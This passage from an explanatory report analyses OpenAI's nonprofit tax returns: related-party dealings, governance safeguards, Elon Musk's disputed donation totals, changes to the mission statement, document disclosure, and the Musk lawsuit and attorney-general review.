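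Schedule R also covers dealings between the nonprofit and its companies. For 2021, it lists $3,593,788 for facilities shared with OpenAI LP, more than twice the nonprofit's total expenses that year, but does not show which side provided the facilities. It also lists $211,009 for shared staff and $228,827 that the partnership reimbursed. For 2024, the nonprofit reported sharing facilities with related organisations, using their services and receiving reimbursements from them, but gave no amounts. It answered "No" when asked whether it shared paid employees with them, which is hard to reconcile with Clark's two salaries.

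### What the nonprofit put into the partnership

The 2024 return does not list the assets that the nonprofit contributed to the partnership at the start or give their value.

The nonprofit's 2018 figures may reflect the transfer. It spent $1.58 million more than it took in that year, but its net assets fell by $4.96 million. The other $3.38 million of the decline could be the recorded value of what it gave the partnership, if the transfer took place before OpenAI announced the partnership. An accounting correction could also explain the difference. There is no such gap in 2019.

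Even if that guess is right, $3.38 million would be a poor measure of what the assets were worth. The software and methods that the laboratory developed itself may have been the most valuable things it had to give, but they would have had little or no value on its books, because accounting rules generally require an organisation to record research as an expense when it pays for it.

### Safeguards and a missing policy

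A charity that joins a business with private investors can risk its tax exemption if the business serves the investors instead of the charity's purpose. Form 990 therefore includes a question about whether the charity followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures and took steps to protect its exempt status. For 2024, the nonprofit answered "Yes", but it wrote in Schedule O that it "does not have a written joint venture policy" with its for-profit subsidiaries.

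The question has two parts, and the nonprofit seems to have answered only the second. "No" would have been more accurate. The error looks careless rather than deceptive, since the nonprofit disclosed in the same return that it had no such policy. It also broke no rule by not having one, because according to the form, tax law does not require the policies in that section.

Instead of a policy, OpenAI lists four safeguards:

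- The nonprofit kept control of the companies so that they would advance its charitable purposes.
- The companies' governing documents had to put those purposes ahead of maximising profits for the other participants.
- The structure kept the companies' activities from flowing through to the nonprofit.
- Contracts with the nonprofit had to be on market terms or on terms that favoured it.

The rest of the return supports the first and third of these, because Schedule R shows the chain of control and the nonprofit received no share of the companies' income. The second and fourth depend on documents that are not attached.

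The return gives one example of the nonprofit using its control. In May 2024, the nonprofit formed a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee spent 90 days on recommendations about matters such as governance, security and transparency, which the nonprofit and its companies adopted. But legal control has practical limits, as in November 2023, when the board had the power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the staff accept the decision.

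### Control since the recapitalisation

Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in OpenAI's announcement of the recapitalisation that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". According to OpenAI's web page about its structure, this control comes from special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors. The nonprofit's stake of about 26% would not normally give it control.

The nonprofit hired more staff of its own in 2026, according to a New York Times article that Slashdot quotes, so future returns may show more pay coming directly from the nonprofit.

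All but one of the nonprofit's directors still sit on the company's board as well, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asked the newspaper whether the nonprofit was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The overlap makes it easier for the nonprofit to know what the company is doing. But when their interests conflict, nearly all of those deciding for the nonprofit also have duties to the company.

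## How have journalists, scholars and litigants used the returns?

Journalists have used the returns to show that Elon Musk could not have given OpenAI the $100 million he said he had donated. A scholar used them to show that the nonprofit had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The returns seem to have mattered much less in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the court had private records of his donations.

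### How much did Musk give?

Musk helped found OpenAI and sat on the nonprofit's board until February 2018. In March 2023 he complained on Twitter that a charity he had given about $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*.

The public copies of OpenAI's returns can omit donors' names, so a reporter who wants to check such a claim has to start with the donors' own filings. Private foundations must name the recipients of their grants on their public returns, and public charities list most of theirs on Schedule I. Subtracting the gifts that other donors made from OpenAI's total leaves the most that Musk could have given:

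Musk's maximum = total contributions − gifts traced to other donors

In May 2023, Mark Harris of the technology news site TechCrunch found that the nonprofit had received no more than $133.2 million through 2021 and that Musk could have given at most about $57 million of it, according to CCStartup's summary of his investigation. Harris must therefore have attributed about $76 million to other donors. The $133.2 million total matches the contributions on the returns.

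The Tribune reported that Harris also found only about $15 million in gifts that definitely came from Musk in documents filed with the IRS and a state regulator. This included a $10 million grant that the Musk Foundation made in 2016 to a nonprofit connected to Sam Altman. Musk's lawyer did not respond to TechCrunch. The day before the investigation appeared, Musk had told CNBC that he had given "on the order of $50 million", half the earlier figure.

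Several other figures have appeared since. OpenAI gave one in March 2024, when it responded to Musk's first lawsuit. Fortune (2024) reported another from the suit Musk filed later that year, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gave a third.

| Date | Where the figure comes from | Musk's donations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk, on Twitter | $100 million |
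| May 2023 | Musk, on CNBC | About $50 million |
| May 2023 | TechCrunch, from public filings | About $15 million traced, about $57 million at most |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Less than $45 million |
| 2024 | Musk's lawsuit | $44.6 million over five years |
| May 2026 | Coverage of the trial | $38 million |

Every figure after the first is below TechCrunch's maximum. OpenAI's statement that other donors had given more than $90 million also fits the returns. If Musk gave $44.6 million of the $138.2 million that the nonprofit had received by the end of 2023, others gave $93.6 million.

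The difference between $44.6 million and $38 million may come from non-cash gifts, which OpenAI's lawyers treated separately in court. The jury never had to decide how much Musk gave, so the verdict does not settle the amount.

Based on the $38 million figure from the trial, Musk gave a little over a quarter of all donations to the nonprofit. His share was probably much larger at the start. OpenAI argued in court that his direct donations stopped in 2017, according to the Daily Journal, and the returns for 2016 and 2017 show $47.0 million in contributions. If the whole $38 million reached the nonprofit in those two years, Musk supplied about 80% of its donations in that period. The share would be lower if an intermediary spent some of the money or passed it on later.

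### Why the trail goes cold

Musk made most of these gifts through intermediaries. The judge's summary judgment order, which FindLaw reproduces, describes two routes. The early money went through an organisation the order calls YC, apparently a charity linked to Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran. After OpenAI gained its tax exemption, Musk contributed through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

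Readers cannot trace a grant made through a donor-advised fund to its original donor from the tax returns alone. Suppose a foundation gives $5 million to a fund at Fidelity Charitable, and the donor then recommends a $5 million grant to OpenAI. The foundation's return names Fidelity Charitable as the recipient. Fidelity Charitable's return lists a grant to OpenAI, but it combines grants from thousands of donors' accounts and does not show whose account funded it. If the donor pays into the fund personally, there is no foundation return either.

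Musk has continued to use donor-advised funds. Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022* found that the Musk Foundation sent $36 million, or 22% of its 2022 grants, to a donor-advised fund at Fidelity Charitable. It called the fund a "black box".

This probably explains most of the gap between the $15 million that TechCrunch could trace and the larger amounts that came out later. TechCrunch's maximum for Musk's giving was more reliable than its traced total, because the maximum depended on identifying other people's gifts rather than his. It could still have been too high, since some of the other donors may also have given through funds that hid their names.

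### Did the charity's money pay for the company?

Earlier in 2023, Musk had tweeted a conversation in which ChatGPT, speculating about OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, concluded that using the nonprofit's resources for the change would have been "highly unethical and illegal". TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman’s AI vision* (2023) checked this against the tax filings. It found that the nonprofit had kept control of its financial assets, worth tens of millions of dollars, and concluded that none of its money had gone into creating the commercial companies.

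The balance sheets support part of this. The nonprofit's total assets rose from $25.9 million at the end of 2018 to $31.0 million a year later, so it did not hand its savings to the new partnership. The unexplained $3.38 million drop in net assets in 2018 was probably an accounting difference rather than a transfer to the partnership. OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for that year labels it an adjustment from the audited financial statements.

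TechCrunch's test covered only financial assets, so it could not detect a transfer of the laboratory's software and research, which made up very little of the balance sheet.

### The changing mission statement

Form 990 asks the charity each year to describe its mission or most significant activities briefly. Simon Willison, a software developer, copied OpenAI's answers from the returns for 2016 to 2024 and published them in a format that shows every edit. These are the changes that Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*:

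| Tax year | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence", help the world build safe AI and share its plans openly |
| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the passage about sharing its plans and working as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | "Benefit humanity as a whole" becomes "benefit humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
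| 2022 and 2023 | OpenAI adds "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was in every version until 2024.

Press coverage got some of this history wrong. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but OpenAI only added the word in its 2022 return. All the earlier statements did mention safe AI. The title is also wrong, because there were six versions and therefore five changes. Gioino described the 2024 return as the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status as a nonprofit, but the nonprofit is still a tax-exempt charity.

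In a 2026 article for The Conversation, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argues that OpenAI signalled with the 2024 edit that it was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. The edit dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return as OpenAI restructured. Neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's now mentions safety explicitly, so it will be hard to hold either board accountable for it, especially since nearly all the directors sit on both.

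In a statement that Gioino quotes, OpenAI said of the shorter mission that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. It said it planned to do this mainly by trying to build safe artificial general intelligence.

There is good evidence that the edit was less abrupt than it looks. OpenAI had already used nearly the same short wording in its March 2024 reply to Musk, where it explained that the mission included building safe AI. On 13 November 2024, Altman signed the 2023 return with the long version, which included "safely". OpenAI was therefore using both versions in 2024, before the next return replaced the long one with the short one.

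OpenAI still discusses safety in the 2024 return, though not in the mission line. In the programme description, it refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" and describes its safety committee, its safety research and outside experts' tests of its models.

Rewording the mission statement on a tax form also does not change the nonprofit's legal purposes, which are set out in its certificate of incorporation. Willison points out that the statement has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. But it is evidence of the mission, and a regulator would also look at the governing documents.

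The removal of the phrase about financial return is harder to dismiss, because the programme description has no equivalent and Altman signed the filing less than three weeks after a restructuring meant to attract more private investment. Elsewhere in the filing, OpenAI says the companies' governing documents put the charitable purposes ahead of maximising profits. That promise is weaker than being free of any need to make money, but it is probably more accurate for a business that depends on investors.

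A weakness of Ebrahim's wider argument is that it equates the nonprofit's 26% stake with control, and so concludes that the nonprofit's board has given up nearly three-quarters of its power over the company. But the article also notes that the nonprofit appoints all of the company's directors, a power that does not depend on the size of its stake.

Ebrahim also lists safety conditions from the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a product it considers too risky, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. These conditions are probably a better basis for accountability than a sentence on Form 990. Whether they work will depend on the directors, and the overlap between the boards remains a fair objection. Ebrahim would have preferred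 a structure like that of The Philadelphia Inquirer, a newspaper and public benefit corporation owned by a nonprofit institute.

### Can the public see the governing documents?

OpenAI wrote "Documents available upon request" in its return for 2018 when describing public access to its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements. By the return for 2024, it had changed this to "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

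The magazine WIRED asked OpenAI for its governing documents and financial statements. OpenAI refused, according to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024), which says that the tax filings had consistently described both as open to the public. Niko Felix, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said that the organisation provided financial statements on request. In a statement quoted by DailyAI, Felix said that since 2022 it had followed industry standards by "not publicly distributing additional internal documents".

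If OpenAI still offered the documents in its filings after 2022, its answer on the form no longer matched its practice. The 2024 answer at least removes that inconsistency. It may also be a further retreat, because it contains no exception for the financial statements that Felix said were available.

The refusal came soon after the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. WIRED thought the conflict-of-interest policy might have helped show the balance of power between Altman and the new board, given his personal investments. The returns confirm that the nonprofit has such a policy, but they do not reproduce it.

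OpenAI's 2024 answer does not necessarily mean that it broke a rule. The form requires a charity to describe its practice, but federal law does not generally require the charity to publish these documents separately. A charity does have to disclose its annual returns and its application for tax exemption. The application normally includes the original governing documents, so the public can more easily see how the nonprofit began than how its bylaws have changed since.

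### What OpenAI told the IRS in 2016

OpenAI gave its exemption application to the Associated Press in 2024. In *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, published by ABC News, the agency reported that the new charity's assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, one of its four founding directors.

The loan may explain why ProPublica marks the 2016 and 2017 returns as reporting transactions with insiders. At the end of 2016, the nonprofit had only $2.7 million in total assets, so by then it had spent or repaid most of whatever it had borrowed.

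The application is also a useful baseline for the later returns. OpenAI told the IRS that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or play any role in developing commercial products. It said it would make its research freely available and release software under open source licences, while keeping ownership of any intellectual property it developed. Its research plans included training an AI to play many different games and building a robot to do housework.

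By 2024 the nonprofit controlled a group of companies with billions of dollars in sales. This doesn't show that OpenAI misled the IRS, because an applicant describes its plans at the time, and charities can change their plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical and that OpenAI would have to report later changes on its annual returns, which it had done. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that its mission had stayed the same and that products, many of them free, had turned out to be the best way to pursue it.

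The promise to keep intellectual property raises a harder question. If the nonprofit owned valuable research when it set up the partnership, whether it got a fair price depends partly on the terms on which it gave up that research.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California in 2024, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business for private gain. He initially sought three times the $44.6 million he said he had donated. By the time of the trial, he was seeking $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026).

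Donors usually have little power to sue over how a charity uses their money, so the details of Musk's donations mattered. OpenAI (2025) argued in an October motion that Musk could not bring the charitable trust claim because the donor-advised funds, rather than Musk himself, had made the cash donations on which it rested. Vanguard and Fidelity had told Musk that the funds would own the money once he paid it in.

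OpenAI's argument was about legal ownership, but in practice Musk seems to have decided where the money went, since neither side could identify a case where a fund or YC had failed to pass it to OpenAI when directed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial.

OpenAI's lawyers listed the IRS's instructions for Form 990 among their authorities, but the order describes the donations by citing exhibits and sworn testimony about the intermediaries. Those records connected Musk to the gifts, which the nonprofit's public returns could not do.

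The outcome of the trial depended instead on whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed. OpenAI argued that he had not, because his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for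 the western states.

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general have a clearer right than donors to enforce a charity's obligations. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former director of the nonprofit, asked California's attorney general for "relator" status, which would have let them sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

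Musk had also asked the court to block the restructuring, arguing in part that OpenAI might never get approval from the California and Delaware attorneys general. The court denied the motion, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2026). A coalition of California nonprofits wanted the state to go further and make OpenAI transfer all its assets to an independent charity.

Both attorneys general instead accepted the October 2025 recapitalisation, with conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the state had secured concessions to ensure that the charitable assets were used for their intended purpose.
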